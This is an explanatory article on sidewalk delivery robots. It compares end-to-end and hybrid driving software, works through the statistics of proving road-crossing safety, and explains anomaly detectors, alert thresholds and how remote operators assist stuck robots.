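HG-DAgger made the robot collide less but reach its goal less often, because it kept leaving the pavement. This may be because corrections mostly show how to swerve, so a network trained on them swerves too much. The comparison comes from He and colleagues, who were testing a rival to their own method and may not have got the best performance out of it. Still, the result gives companies reason to doubt that their intervention records alone will improve the driving.

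Preference training also made the robot leave the pavement more often, in 14% of trials instead of 1%. On another simulated robot, with different dynamics and a different camera, it raised the success rate from 24% to 35% but the collision rate from 21% to 49%. Before preference training, about half of that robot's trials ended without a success, a collision or a pavement departure, probably because it ran out of time. It seems to have hit fewer things before the training because it got stuck more often.

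The researchers also tested FlowPilot on real pavements, on 16 routes totalling 2.8 km. People controlled the robot for 2.0% of the distance before preference training and 1.2% afterwards. If each version drove every route, those figures equal about 56 and 34 metres, and one awkward encounter could explain much of the difference. The retrained version also did better in a further 17.8 km of tests at dusk and at night.

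These are good results for a robot with one camera and no map. CityWalker, an earlier network trained on web videos of people walking through cities, needed help for 14.6% of the distance on the 2.8 km test. But the operator took over before anything dangerous happened, so the test doesn't show how often the network would crash on its own.

FlowPilot also got stuck in a narrow passage with pedestrians and other robots, where it kept stopping until somebody intervened. At a crossing, it stood still as long as a pedestrian was nearby and never edged forward for a better view. He et al. add that a single camera can struggle with reflective obstacles.

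Even this policy didn't do all the driving. A short piece of ordinary code turned its path into wheel commands, capped the speed at 1.5 metres per second and slowed the robot in sharp turns.

### A hundred boxes of popcorn

He and colleagues compared trained networks with one another. *CostNav* (Kim, Seong and colleagues, 2025) compares trained networks with written navigation code, using a simulated delivery robot that carries popcorn across a busy 200-by-200-metre district. Two of the seven systems tested ran Nav2, an open-source navigation package that plans with written rules, a map and lidar. The other five were end-to-end policies that the researchers had trained further on about 41 hours of remote driving. Each system made 100 deliveries.

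| Method | Delivered on time, intact | Popcorn spoiled | Out of time | Needed physical rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nav2, locating itself by GPS | 46 | 29 | 3 | 22 |
| Nav2, locating itself on its map | 43 | 12 | 12 | 33 |
| CANVAS (learned) | 70 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| ViNT (learned) | 10 | 0 | 54 | 36 |
| NoMaD (learned) | 1 | 0 | 78 | 21 |
| GNM (learned) | 0 | 0 | 84 | 16 |
| NavDP (learned) | 0 | 0 | 91 | 9 |

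CANVAS beat the better Nav2 version by 24 deliveries, far more than chance would explain in 100 runs. But 19 of the 24 come from popcorn that Nav2 spoiled and three from late arrivals. Only the other two come from the robot tipping over or hitting something so hard that a person had to rescue it. The runs therefore show that the learned policy is better at delivery, but a difference of two is too small to show whether it is safer.

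The popcorn result is also partly due to the instructions. Kim and colleagues told the people who recorded the training data to drive smoothly so that the food wouldn't spill, but they tuned Nav2 to keep up its speed so that it would arrive on time. Nav2 swerved around pedestrians instead of slowing down. Adding a penalty for sharp turns to Nav2 might close much of the gap.

Four of the five learned policies hardly worked. GNM, ViNT and NoMaD steer by a series of images taken along the route. When a robot using one of them left the route to avoid somebody, its camera view no longer matched any of the images and it couldn't find its way back, which is another example of compounding error. The same three policies reached the goal in 19% to 27% of trials on He and colleagues' 20-metre stretches. Kim and colleagues warn that more tuning might have helped the weaker policies. Several of CostNav's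 developers had also worked on CANVAS, the winning policy, so they probably knew more about tuning it than about tuning the others.

Kim and colleagues then tried CANVAS on a real robot, which completed five of eight deliveries. The failures involved plants and a fence. This 63% success rate is close to the 70% in simulation, as they say, but eight runs are very few. A robot with a true success rate anywhere between about 25% and 91% could plausibly complete five of eight deliveries.

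### Coco gives up the joystick

Coco began with people steering its robots remotely, which is expensive but produces the recordings that imitation learning needs. In February 2026 it launched Coco 2, which the company says drives fully autonomously instead of relying on remote drivers (Jones, 2026, *Coco’s new delivery robot is hitting the streets*). The robot can also leave the pavement for streets and bike lanes, where it may travel at up to 13 mph (21 km/h).

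Coco's robots take about a week to map a new city, and the software also practises in a digital replica of it. Jones doesn't report whether Coco uses one trained network for the driving or combines trained parts with written rules, so "fully autonomous" doesn't necessarily mean "end-to-end". Coco could also give up remote driving and still use remote assistance.

All of this is Coco's own account. Jones gives no intervention rate for either generation of robot and no outside test. Someone outside Coco could provide evidence by counting how often people helped the old and new robots on similar routes.

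The higher speed also makes old recordings less useful for training. Recordings of pavement driving at 5 mph contain few examples of what a bike lane looks like at 13 mph, or of how early a robot must brake there. Unless Coco's operators also drove on roads at that speed, the company would have had to get those examples from simulation or from the new robots.

### Three hundred days without a failure

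Pavement experiments can show that a policy is promising, but even 17.8 km without a crash would support only the claim that the robot crashes less than once every 6 km. Road crossings need much stronger evidence. Heinla gives the example of a 1% failure rate, which would mean 1,000 failures a day at Starship's 100,000 daily crossings.

Suppose a company wants to show that its robots fail at fewer than one crossing in 10 million, or once in 100 days for a fleet of that size. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of getting through n crossings without a failure is

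(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

The company can be 95% confident that the rate is below p once a fleet with rate p would have only a 5% chance of such a clean record. Setting that chance, e^(−pn), to 0.05 gives pn ≈ 3, so n ≈ 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free crossings needed | Time at 100,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | about 7 hours |
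| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 30 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 300 days |

A single failure raises the last requirement to about 47 million crossings, or 474 days. The calculation also assumes that the crossings are typical of later ones and that the software stays the same. A company that releases a new version every month collects only 3 million crossings with each, so a month without failures can rule out only failure rates of 1 in a million or higher. The company could keep the same version for 300 days, but it would have to leave known faults unrepaired during that time.

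Starship's total of about 200 million crossings is more than six times the 30 million needed. But the software changed over the years it took to reach that total, and people helped with some of the crossings, so even a spotless record would not show how the current software performs alone.

This calculation is the same however engineers built the software, so if the road record were the only evidence, a hybrid system would need the same 30 million crossings as an end-to-end policy.

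### Testing the brake without the driver

Heinla must therefore be relying on some other kind of evidence. In TBPN Digest's paraphrase, he accepts that end-to-end driving may be technically possible, but considers it very hard to prove safe. He thinks it is much easier to make the safety case to regulators for a hybrid. The digest doesn't give his reason, but the most plausible one is that engineers can test the parts of a hybrid separately.

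Suppose a trained policy makes a dangerous move at one crossing in 10,000, and a separate emergency brake fails to stop one dangerous move in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, both happen together at one crossing in 10 million. By the rule of three, the company could support the policy's rate with 30,000 clean crossings and the brake's with 3,000 clean tests. It would need days instead of 300 of them. (The joint confidence is a little lower, at least 90%, because either estimate could be wrong.)

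The argument depends entirely on the policy and the brake failing independently, and often they don't. If both rely on the same camera, low sun can blind both. If the brake misses half of the policy's dangerous moves, the combined rate is one failure in 20,000 crossings, or five a day at Starship's volume instead of one every 100 days. Different types of sensor can also fail together, as they did at the Chicago bus shelter.

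A company could instead measure how often the brake works when the policy makes a dangerous move on the road. To show that the brake misses fewer than one in 1,000 dangerous moves, the company needs to record 3,000 of them without a miss. If the policy makes one dangerous move per 10,000 crossings, that will take the same 30 million crossings the company was trying to avoid.

Engineers can test a brake that is separate from the driving policy by staging failures. They can order a robot to drive at a dummy, a pram or a sheet of glass, in sun and rain, and count how often the brake stops it. They don't have to wait for the policy to make the mistake or understand why it would. This test doesn't work for an end-to-end policy with no separate brake. Engineers can stage the same scene, but they can't force the policy to make its rare mistake, and there is no separate brake to stop the robot if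 it does.

Staged tests cover only the situations that testers think of, and they may not think of a baby goat. So Heinla is right that a hybrid can be easier to prove safe, provided that the check has its own way of sensing obstacles and the engineers test it on the things that fool the policy. A check written in C++ that relied on the same camera as the policy would not be enough.

### The case for leaving the rules out

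Alex Kendall runs Wayve, a British company that sells end-to-end driving software to carmakers. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, he said that attempts to join a rule-based system to a learned one often get "the worst of both worlds" or just add cost and complexity.

Kendall mainly argues that a car meets something new on every trip, so it must handle situations that neither its rules nor its training data cover. Wayve had driven in over 500 cities that year, and its software drove a new Nissan model for journalists in Tokyo four months after first arriving there. Wayve's cars also nudge forward at blind turns until they can see, which Kendall calls emergent behaviour. FlowPilot's failure to do this at a crossing therefore doesn't prove that a trained network can't learn it.

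Kendall said engineers now have good tools for examining such a network, though five or ten years ago it was reasonable to object that nobody could understand one. He also thinks it naive to expect that anyone could trace a complex machine's behaviour to a single line of code. This is a fair point about hybrids, whose readable rules still depend on unreadable detectors.

But driving in many cities doesn't show that a system has a low failure rate. Wayve was then still working with carmakers to get from driver assistance to driverless cars, so its results are weak evidence of what happens when nobody is ready to take over. Kendall said that Wayve can't just add more data and hope that the errors go away. He wants an architecture that is safe by design, with a safety case for its behaviour, and so accepts Heinla's burden of proof. He doesn't explain in the interview how Wayve would meet it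 without the hard constraints he criticises.

### Waymo's answer

Waymo, Google's sister company, runs the driverless taxis with the longest record and has moved a long way towards Kendall's position. It once used separate models for pedestrians, cars and traffic lights. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) calls that arrangement "modular spaghetti" that nobody can maintain at scale. Starship's design is open to the same criticism.

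Waymo trains its main model end to end, according to the company's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). A training signal from the final driving decision can adjust every part of the model, including the part that processes sensor data. But unlike a strictly end-to-end policy, the model also has to output objects, their attributes and the layout of the road in a form that other software can check.

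A separate layer in the car then checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any path that would break one or risk a collision. In the August article, Waymo calls this layer "non-negotiable". Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at the scale it operates.

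Waymo has commercial reasons to say so, as Axios points out, because stricter standards would favour the company with the most driverless miles. Those miles don't prove the claim either, because they reflect the performance of the whole system, including its lidar, radar and maps. Waymo doesn't say in either article how many paths the layer blocked or how the system performs with the layer switched off, so a reader can't tell how much of the safety comes from the check and how much from a good driver that rarely needs it.

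Waymo describes the check as AI-based, with methods such as reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards and penalties, so it isn't a simple written rule either. Judging a finished path is easier than inventing one, so the check may well be more reliable than the driving model. But according to the 2025 article, the driving model also produces signals for validating its paths. If the check depends on those signals, it could also miss a pedestrian who is missing from the model's list. Waymo calls the checking layer independent but doesn't explain how far its sensing is separate.

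The two camps are closer than their slogans suggest. *Learned driving*, a page by a University of Tartu research group, describes the trade-off between software made of many modules, which is complex and prone to failure, and a neural network, which may fail without warning. Waymo accepts both criticisms, so it trains one large model and checks what the model proposes. Kendall accepts the need for a safety case. The camps still disagree about whether a separate check should be able to overrule the trained driver.

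For a delivery robot, the argument for such a check is stronger than Kendall allows. A car that brakes hard for a shadow on a motorway may cause a crash, but a robot at walking pace can usually stop for one safely, so its brake can be far more cautious. The robot also has less computing power than a car, and a short-range brake with its own ultrasonic sensors needs very little. But at the kerb, such a brake can't detect an approaching car early enough for the robot to decide whether to cross.

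## How does a robot recognise that it needs help?

A robot needs something besides its emergency brake to trigger a call for help, because the brake can stop it but doesn't alert anyone who could get it moving again. In 2017 Nick Handrick, who ran Starship's operations in Washington, said a robot would call an operator, for example, at an unfamiliar driveway or next to a parked car with flashing lights, according to Michigan Public's *Hungry?*. Engineers can train a detector to find flashing lights. An unfamiliar driveway is harder to detect, because the software has to recognise that its training data contained nothing like it.

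### Six triggers

The simplest trigger is a written rule that makes the robot call an operator at certain places or during certain events, however clear the scene looks. A company can mark a difficult junction on the map so that the robot always waits there for approval. Under one such rule at Avride, the operator gets an alert if somebody tries to open or steal a robot, according to a company statement in Fox News' *Food delivery robot rolls on through icy streets in Dallas*. A rule tied to a place works even when the robot misperceives the scene, but it produces many unnecessary calls. Ohio State's robots made a record 2,054 deliveries on 23 January 2026, ahead of a winter storm, Axios reports. If each trip had crossed one marked junction on the way out and on the way back, operators would have received over 4,000 calls that day.

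A robot can also call for help when it makes no progress, either because its planner finds no acceptable path or because it hasn't moved for a set time. It may try to free itself first. *InFeR* (Wang, Loo and Hsu, 2025) tested this on a four-legged robot. When the software flags a scene as unfamiliar, it also marks the part of the image responsible. The robot then turns away from that side or retraces its steps, and calls for help only after several attempts have failed. In 20 staged trials of each problem, the software detected every blacked-out camera, every dead end and 90% of the obstacles that suddenly appeared close by. With the better of two driving networks, the robot correctly gave up and called for help in 95% of the dead-end trials, taking about 11 seconds on average.

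*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes *Sentinel*, a monitor that uses a vision-language model to judge whether the robot is making progress. This model is a large network trained on images and text that can describe a scene in words. A separate detector looks for erratic changes in the robot's planned movements. Both might miss a robot rolling into wet cement, because it would move smoothly and appear to make progress until its wheels sank.

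Low confidence is another trigger. The software may call an operator when a network's score for an object is low, or when the network's output conflicts with other sensors, as with Starship's unrecognised scooters. A detector of unfamiliar input instead measures how much the input differs from the training data, regardless of how the network classifies the object. A second model can also assess the whole scene, as in Avride's system.

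Finally, a person may notice the problem. A passer-by can see a robot stuck behind a bin, but needs a way to contact the company. An operator watching the video may spot trouble that no software has flagged, but can also miss things on video. GRASP Lab reports that a Coco operator steered a robot through a Chicago bus shelter whose glass was hard to see.

### Why a high score doesn't mean a familiar scene

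It would be convenient if a network's score fell whenever the scene was new, since the software already computes it. But the arithmetic behind the score doesn't ensure this. A classifier first gives each class a raw number z, and then usually converts these numbers into scores that add up to 1 with the softmax function:

score of class i = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ))

Suppose the surface model gives ordinary pavement raw numbers of 6 for pavement, 2 for road, 1 for grass and 1 for gravel. Softmax converts these to a score of 0.97 for pavement. Wet cement resembles all four classes less, so the model might give it 3, −1, −2 and −2. The score for pavement is still 0.97, because softmax depends only on the differences between the raw numbers. The drop of 3 in all four numbers could have served as a warning, but softmax cancels it out.

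The score can even rise as the input gets stranger. If a surface is flatter and greyer than any real pavement, the raw numbers might double to 12, 4, 2 and 2, which would raise the pavement score to 0.9996.

Calibration doesn't prevent a network from being confidently wrong about surfaces unlike those in its training data. Engineers calibrate the network on labelled images, which mostly resemble that data. It could be right about 97% of the surfaces it scores at 0.97 in those images and still be wrong about every patch of wet cement.

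### Comparing several networks

Engineers can instead train an ensemble, a group of networks that learn the same task from different random starting weights. Training makes their outputs similar on familiar images but not necessarily on unfamiliar ones, so disagreement suggests that the input is new. On dry pavement, five networks might give pavement scores of 0.97, 0.95, 0.98, 0.96 and 0.97, with a standard deviation of 0.01. On wet cement they might give 0.97, 0.40, 0.88, 0.15 and 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.31. The first network gives 0.97 on both surfaces, so a robot using it alone could not distinguish them by score.

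Five networks also need about five times the computing power of one, and computing power is scarce on a delivery robot. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) leaves ensembles out of its comparison partly for this reason. The networks can also agree on a wrong answer because they all learned from the same examples. If every flat grey surface in the training data was pavement, all five may classify wet cement as pavement.

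For an end-to-end policy that generates paths partly at random, engineers can get something similar from a single network by having it propose many paths for the same scene. The spread of the paths isn't a good measure, though. At the lamp post in the earlier example, half of the proposed paths may pass on the left and half on the right, which is a wide spread but perfectly good driving. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, use entropy, which measures how evenly the proposals are scattered over the possible choices:

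H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

Here p is the share of proposed paths in each of n bins. If two bins each hold half of the paths, the entropy is 1 bit. If the paths are spread evenly over eight bins, the entropy is 3 bits, and the network's output contains no clear plan.

### Measuring the distance from known data

A more direct method is to compare the live input with known data. *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) describes recording images while the robot does its job normally, then treating a large deviation from those images as an anomaly. Comparing pixels works poorly outdoors, where a passing cloud can change all of them. The software usually compares features instead, which are lists of numbers that a trained network produces to summarise each image. Similar scenes should have similar features, so the software can group the known features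 into clusters and measure how far a new image's features are from the nearest cluster.

Another method, random network distillation, needs no explicit distance measure. Engineers train one network to imitate the output of another, which has fixed random weights, using familiar data. The imitation is good on inputs like those in training and usually poor on others, so the difference between the two outputs serves as a novelty score. Both networks can be small.

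But Kang and Seo (2026) point out in *CUSP* that unfamiliar terrain may be safe, and familiar terrain may become unsafe because of how the robot moves on it. A pavement covered in Halloween decorations may look very strange but be easy to drive on, while a thin layer of ice looks much like a wet pavement. In the tests by Römer and colleagues, the cluster method flagged 76% of the robot's successful runs.

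### Setting the threshold

All of these methods produce a number, so engineers must decide how high it has to be before the robot calls for help. Conformal prediction sets that threshold with a known limit on the rate of false alarms. Engineers record the highest novelty score from each of, say, 99 successful trips and set the threshold at the 90th lowest. If the next successful trip takes place under the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at most a 10 in 100 chance of exceeding the threshold.

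For n trips and a permitted false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the k-th lowest score, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

The method works with any novelty score, even a bad one, and makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed. But guaranteeing a low false-alarm rate requires many trips. With ten trips, the lowest rate it can guarantee is 1 in 11, or about 9%, and a 1% limit requires at least 99. Römer and colleagues had ten successful runs for each of their two real-world tasks. The limit also applies to the average rate across the calibration sets that engineers might have collected, so one particular set may give a somewhat higher rate.

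The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures, because engineers calibrate the detector only on successes. A detector that assigned random scores would meet the 10% limit on false alarms and still miss about 90% of failures.

The guarantee also depends on new trips resembling the calibration trips (strictly, on exchangeability, which means that the order of the trips carries no information). An unfamiliar situation violates this by definition. Xu and colleagues trained a two-armed robot to clean up a spill with white and grey towels, then gave it a green one. In some of their tests with changed scenes, thresholds calibrated only on familiar scenes flagged nearly every run, including successful runs. *MOON* (2026), which tests simulated robots that follow written directions, reports a smaller rise in false alarms. On one set of routes, the detector flagged 13.0% of the successful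 runs although the threshold was set for 10%, because the calibration routes came from buildings used in training. It also missed 43.7% of the failed runs.

A delivery company could therefore expect more false alarms when it opens in a new city or when the first snow falls. Once its robots had completed some successful trips in the new conditions, it could use those trips to recalibrate, as Xu and colleagues did in some of their tests.

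Conformal prediction can also determine when a robot asks for help. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) applies it to robots that plan from spoken or written instructions. The software keeps every option that scores above a calibrated threshold, and if more than one remains, the robot asks a person to choose. The guarantee covers task completion, but only if the person gives the right help.

### How many failures do the detectors catch?

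Römer and colleagues' system, FIPER, combines a novelty score from random network distillation with the entropy of the proposed actions. They tested it on five tasks, including sorting blocks and pushing a chair. Three of the tasks were simulated and two were real. The table gives averages over the five tasks. "Both" means the novelty score and the entropy must each exceed a threshold, and "either" means one is enough.

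| Alarm rule | Threshold | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | set separately for each moment | 91% | 35% |
| Both | conformal band that varies over time | 72% | 16% |
| Both | one conformal value for the whole run | 59% | 13% |
| Either | one conformal value for the whole run | 93% | 57% |

The threshold that caught 91% of failures limits false alarms only at each moment, so it doesn't guarantee a limit for a whole run. The conformal thresholds do, and the researchers set them for false-alarm rates between 1% and 10%. These thresholds still flagged 13% and 16% of the successful runs, probably because many tests involved altered objects and positions that the guarantee doesn't cover.

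Results also vary a lot between tasks. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) retested FIPER and other detectors on a real robot. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone, so guessing scores 50%. FIPER scored 51% when the robot folded cloth and 80% when it picked up cubes. A version of *SAFE* (2025), which predicts failure from the internal features of the network that controls the robot, scored between 68% and 89%. ReAP, which predicts how the scene will change if the robot makes its planned movement, scored between 71% and 90%. Liu and colleagues were comparing rivals with their own method. ReAP also needs examples of failed runs for training, which a company would not want to collect near traffic.

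These robots mostly handled objects on tables. Kang and Seo's test is closer to a delivery robot's work. They used a wheeled robot on rough outdoor ground, at five sites that weren't in the training data, and allowed each method about ten false alarms per hour of normal driving. The CUSP method caught 85 of 142 hazards, while the best of nine other methods caught 26. In 64 of the 85 cases, the alarm came more than two seconds before a person took over.

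Much of CUSP's advantage came from how the researchers labelled the training data. A person watching a robot often sees trouble coming but waits a little before taking over, so three annotators reviewed the video and marked the first moment at which continuing would lead into the hazard. When Kang and Seo trained the same network on the takeover times instead, it caught only 34 hazards. Delivery companies routinely record when operators take over, so they may have plenty of data that is labelled too late.

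Even so, CUSP missed 57 hazards, or 40%. Some lay behind a crest or below the view of its low camera, so no analysis of the image could have found them. A knee-high delivery robot has a similar view.

### Avride's watcher in the cloud

Avride uses a vision-language model to look for situations that its robots' own software may not interpret correctly. *Context is king* (Nefedov, 2026) describes the system, which Avride had put into live service by July 2026. Nefedov runs Avride's delivery business, so this is the company's own account.

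Nefedov gives the example of a police officer on the pavement. The robot's own networks can detect the officer, but the officer may be walking home or guarding a crime scene, which the robot should avoid. To tell the two situations apart, the software has to process the tape, the parked cars and the other people together. Nefedov also mentions fresh cement that looks like ordinary grey pavement.

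While the robot drives itself, it sends a camera snapshot to the cloud every few seconds, after blurring faces and number plates on board. A vision-language model there turns the images into a description of the street. Avride's engineers have written a detailed prompt listing the unusual, sensitive or complex situations to look for, and the model tags matching scenes. A critical tag alerts the remote assistance team, and an assistant opens the live video to check that the robot gives way or stays clear. In one case, the robot had already yielded to first responders with a stretcher when the assistant began monitoring it.

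The model never steers the robot. Avride hopes to move it on board once the hardware is powerful enough.

Unlike with a novelty detector, engineers can tell the watcher in words what matters, so it can ignore Halloween decorations and flag a fire hose. But as with a written rule, somebody has to think of the situation before it can go in the prompt, although a vision-language model can probably match "construction work" to many more scenes than a line of code could. The watcher also relies on the robot's camera images, so it too may miss glass that is invisible in them.

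The interval between snapshots also matters. Nefedov describes the system as a five-second pipeline. At the 5 to 8 km/h listed on Avride's *delivery robot* page, the robot covers 7 to 11 metres in that time. If it comes round a corner 5 metres from wet cement just after sending a snapshot, it can be in the cement before it sends another. The watcher is better suited to scenes that are visible from a distance, such as a fire engine blocking the street.

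Avride originally built the pipeline to pick out rare scenes for training its networks. Nefedov writes that it proved "exceptionally accurate" at this, so the company started using it for alerts. Missing a scene is more serious in an alert system, because the robot may drive into a crime scene that the system fails to flag, whereas missing a goat when selecting training data loses Avride one useful picture.

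Nefedov doesn't say what share of the important scenes the model misses, how often it raises a false alarm, or how many alerts an assistant gets in a shift. He also doesn't say how long an alert takes to reach somebody, whether the robot slows down meanwhile, or what happens if the mobile connection drops. Avride regularly tries new models from different suppliers, so even published error rates would soon need updating.

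### A hundred false alarms for every real one

*Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Sotomi, Kodi and colleagues, 2025) reports 91.2% accuracy for a similar hazard-reporting system in a study with 30 users. Accuracy alone wouldn't show how useful such a system would be on the street, because that also depends on how rare the hazards are.

Suppose 1 snapshot in 10,000 needs a person's attention, and the watcher catches 95% of these but also flags 1% of the snapshots that don't need attention. Out of a million snapshots, 100 need attention, and the watcher flags 95 of them. It also raises 9,999 false alarms on the other 999,900. Only 95 of the 10,094 alerts, or 0.94%, are real. These figures are invented, but the result doesn't depend much on the details.

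In general, if π is the share of snapshots that need attention, r the share of these that the watcher catches, and f its false-alarm rate, then the share of alerts that are real is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

When hazards are this rare, lowering f increases the share far more than raising r does. Raising r to 100% without changing f would increase the share only from 0.94% to 0.99%. The next table shows the effect of lowering f for a fleet of 125 robots, the size of Ohio State's. It assumes that all of them are driving and that each sends a snapshot every five seconds. Together they send 90,000 snapshots an hour, nine of which need attention.

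| False-alarm rate | False alarms per hour | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 49% |

The 1% rate isn't especially pessimistic. It amounts to about seven false alarms an hour for each robot, while Kang and Seo allowed ten.

Engineers can reduce false alarms by raising the alert threshold, but the watcher will then miss more real hazards. The right threshold depends on how much harm each error does. If checking an alert takes c seconds of an operator's time, and missing a real hazard does as much harm as wasting L seconds of that time, an alert is worth sending whenever the probability that it is real exceeds c/L. For example, if c is 10 and L is 10,000 (a little under three hours), the threshold is 0.1%, so an alert with a 1% chance of being real is worth checking.

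That calculation assumes that the company can hire as many operators as it needs. At 10 seconds each, 900 false alarms an hour would take up all the time of two and a half people. It also assumes that an operator checks the hundredth alert as carefully as the first. After 99 false alarms, many people would start to dismiss alerts without looking properly, which lowers the share of hazards caught.

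Operators would have less work if the software responded to alarms itself, but false alarms can then directly cause failures. In the MOON experiments, the software responded by clearing part of the robot's memory of its route. On one set of routes, this caused failures in half of the runs that had raised an alarm but would otherwise have succeeded.

### Waiting for a second snapshot

The watcher could wait until it has flagged two snapshots in a row before alerting an operator. If errors in successive snapshots were independent, it would flag an ordinary pair with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, and a real hazard that stayed in view with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. If 1 pair in 10,000 showed a real hazard, the share of alerts that were real would rise from under 1% to about 47%, but the watcher would miss about 10 hazards in every 100 instead of 5.

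But successive errors usually aren't independent, because the cause of a false alarm, such as a shop-window dummy in a police uniform, may still be there five seconds later. If half of all false alarms persisted into the next snapshot, only 1.8% of the alerts would be real. Waiting helps with a momentary reflection or a blurred image, but much less with something that consistently looks like a hazard.

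Software can also add up evidence over time instead of counting flags. CUSP does this with a method called CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum". At each frame t, it takes the hazard score zₜ, measured in units of its normal variation, subtracts a fixed allowance k, and adds the result to a running total that can't fall below zero:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

The alarm sounds when the total C reaches a threshold h. Suppose h is 8 and k, the amount subtracted at each frame, is 3. A single spike of 10 takes the total to 7, and if the score then drops to 0, the total falls to 4, 1 and 0 without an alarm. A steady score of 5 is lower but lasts, so the total rises to 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the alarm sounds at the fourth frame.

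Kang and Seo compared CUSUM with other ways of using the same scores, all with a target of ten false alarms an hour. CUSUM caught 85 hazards, judging each frame separately caught 53, a moving average caught 37, and adding up the scores over a fixed window caught 26. Some ways of combining frames can therefore catch fewer hazards than judging each frame separately. They argue that CUSUM does better because about 97% of normal frames score below the allowance and add nothing to the total.

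CUSP analyses two frames a second, so four frames span a second and a half. At Avride's interval, four snapshots would span 15 seconds, in which a robot covers 21 to 33 metres. To avoid this, the robot could slow down and send snapshots more often after the first flag, and the operator would get an alert only if the flags continued. Most false alarms that lasted for just one image would then delay the delivery by a few seconds without interrupting the operator.

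## What does the remote operator do, and how quickly?

An operator who opens the video after an alert may only have to watch, as Avride's assistant did when the robot had already given way to the stretcher. If the robot needs help, the operator can confirm what it has detected, approve a manoeuvre, draw a path or take over the driving. The robot depends more on the mobile link as the operator takes more control.

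### From a yes to a joystick

Sometimes the operator only needs to supply a missing fact. *Navigating the Last Mile* (2025), an interview study from the University of Haifa, gives the example of a change in ground height. The operator marks the place as a ramp and tells the robot to continue on that basis. The robot still plans its path, sets its speed and brakes. If the message never arrives, the robot stays where it is. A late message about a ramp does no harm because the ramp will still be there in a minute, but a message that the road is clear can be out of date after a second or two.

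The operator approves a manoeuvre by sending a "go" to a robot that has stopped to wait for it. One Haifa interviewee described this at a complicated T-junction. An approval can also suspend a written rule for a single occasion. Dmitry Polishchuk, who ran self-driving cars at the Russian company Yandex, told VentureBeat in 2020 that an operator could permit a car to cross a lane marking to get past an accident, and the car would then choose a safe moment itself. He said this needed less bandwidth than remote driving and could work over a less stable connection.

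If an approval is lost, the robot waits longer. A late approval is harmless if the robot checks the traffic again before it moves. But if the robot treats the approval as proof that the road is empty, a three-second delay can be dangerous, because a car at 50 km/h travels 42 metres in that time. Engineers can reduce this danger by making approvals expire after about a second. The wait can also confuse drivers. According to another interviewee, a robot may signal with its lights that it is about to cross but then take a few seconds to start, so the driver who stopped for it gives up waiting and sets off at the same moment as the robot.

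Drawing a path gives the operator more control. Some systems let the operator click on a destination on a map, while others let them draw the exact route, for example around a parked lorry. The robot still has to follow the path, control its wheels and avoid anyone who steps in the way. If the path never arrives, the robot keeps waiting, and if it arrives late, it may lead through a spot where somebody is now standing. The software also has to keep the path fixed to the ground. If the robot rolls half a metre after sending the image and the software doesn't correct for this, the whole path shifts by half a metre, perhaps over the kerb.

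In remote driving, the operator steers with a joystick, a steering wheel or keyboard arrow keys. One company in the Haifa study used an Xbox controller. The robot's software turns the commands into motor power and may also brake on its own in an emergency, as Serve's does. Commands arrive in a steady stream, and each one is right only for the place where the operator last saw the robot, so a late command to turn makes the robot turn too far along the pavement. If a command is lost, the robot keeps following the previous one unless a timer stops it.

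Polishchuk doubted that remote driving could ever be safe enough, because a mobile connection is almost never completely stable for long. He was talking about cars, which are faster and heavier than delivery robots. But most of the Haifa participants also preferred remote assistance over remote driving, partly because of cost. One said that companies don't want to add sensors and communications equipment to a robot just so somebody can occasionally drive it.

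### Seven steps to get past a skip

Getting help takes much longer than sending a message. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes the sequence for cars, based on interviews with experts. The vehicle alerts the operator while bringing itself to a safe stop. The operator connects, assesses the scene and decides whether to assist the vehicle or drive it remotely. Afterwards the vehicle drives itself again, and the operator watches for a while before disconnecting.

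Suppose a delivery robot finds a builder's skip across the pavement. The times below are invented, except the ten seconds for understanding the scene, which is consistent with an experiment described later.

| Step | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The robot stops and sends an alert | 1 s |
| Queue | The alert waits for a free operator | 0 s or much longer |
| Connection | The operator opens the live video | 2 s |
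| Understanding | The operator works out where the robot is and what is in its way | 10 s |
| Decision | The operator chooses a way round | 3 s |
| Command | The operator draws the path and sends it | 4 s |
| Return of control | The robot checks the path and drives on while the operator watches | 5 s |

With no queue, this takes 25 seconds. Sending the messages over the network takes well under one second of that, so a faster network would hardly shorten it.

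The queue depends on how the company organises its control room. In some control rooms in the Haifa study, a supervisor sees all the waiting calls on one screen and assigns them, while in others software assigns them. One company had observers who could only watch and had to pass every problem to an operator, which adds a step. When the same person both watches and helps, the call goes straight to someone who can act, but that person then has less attention for the other robots.

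Some companies also give operators a script for the decision. If the robot has a fault, operators may have to read its logs, restart a camera or the onboard computer, and check the battery before trying anything else.

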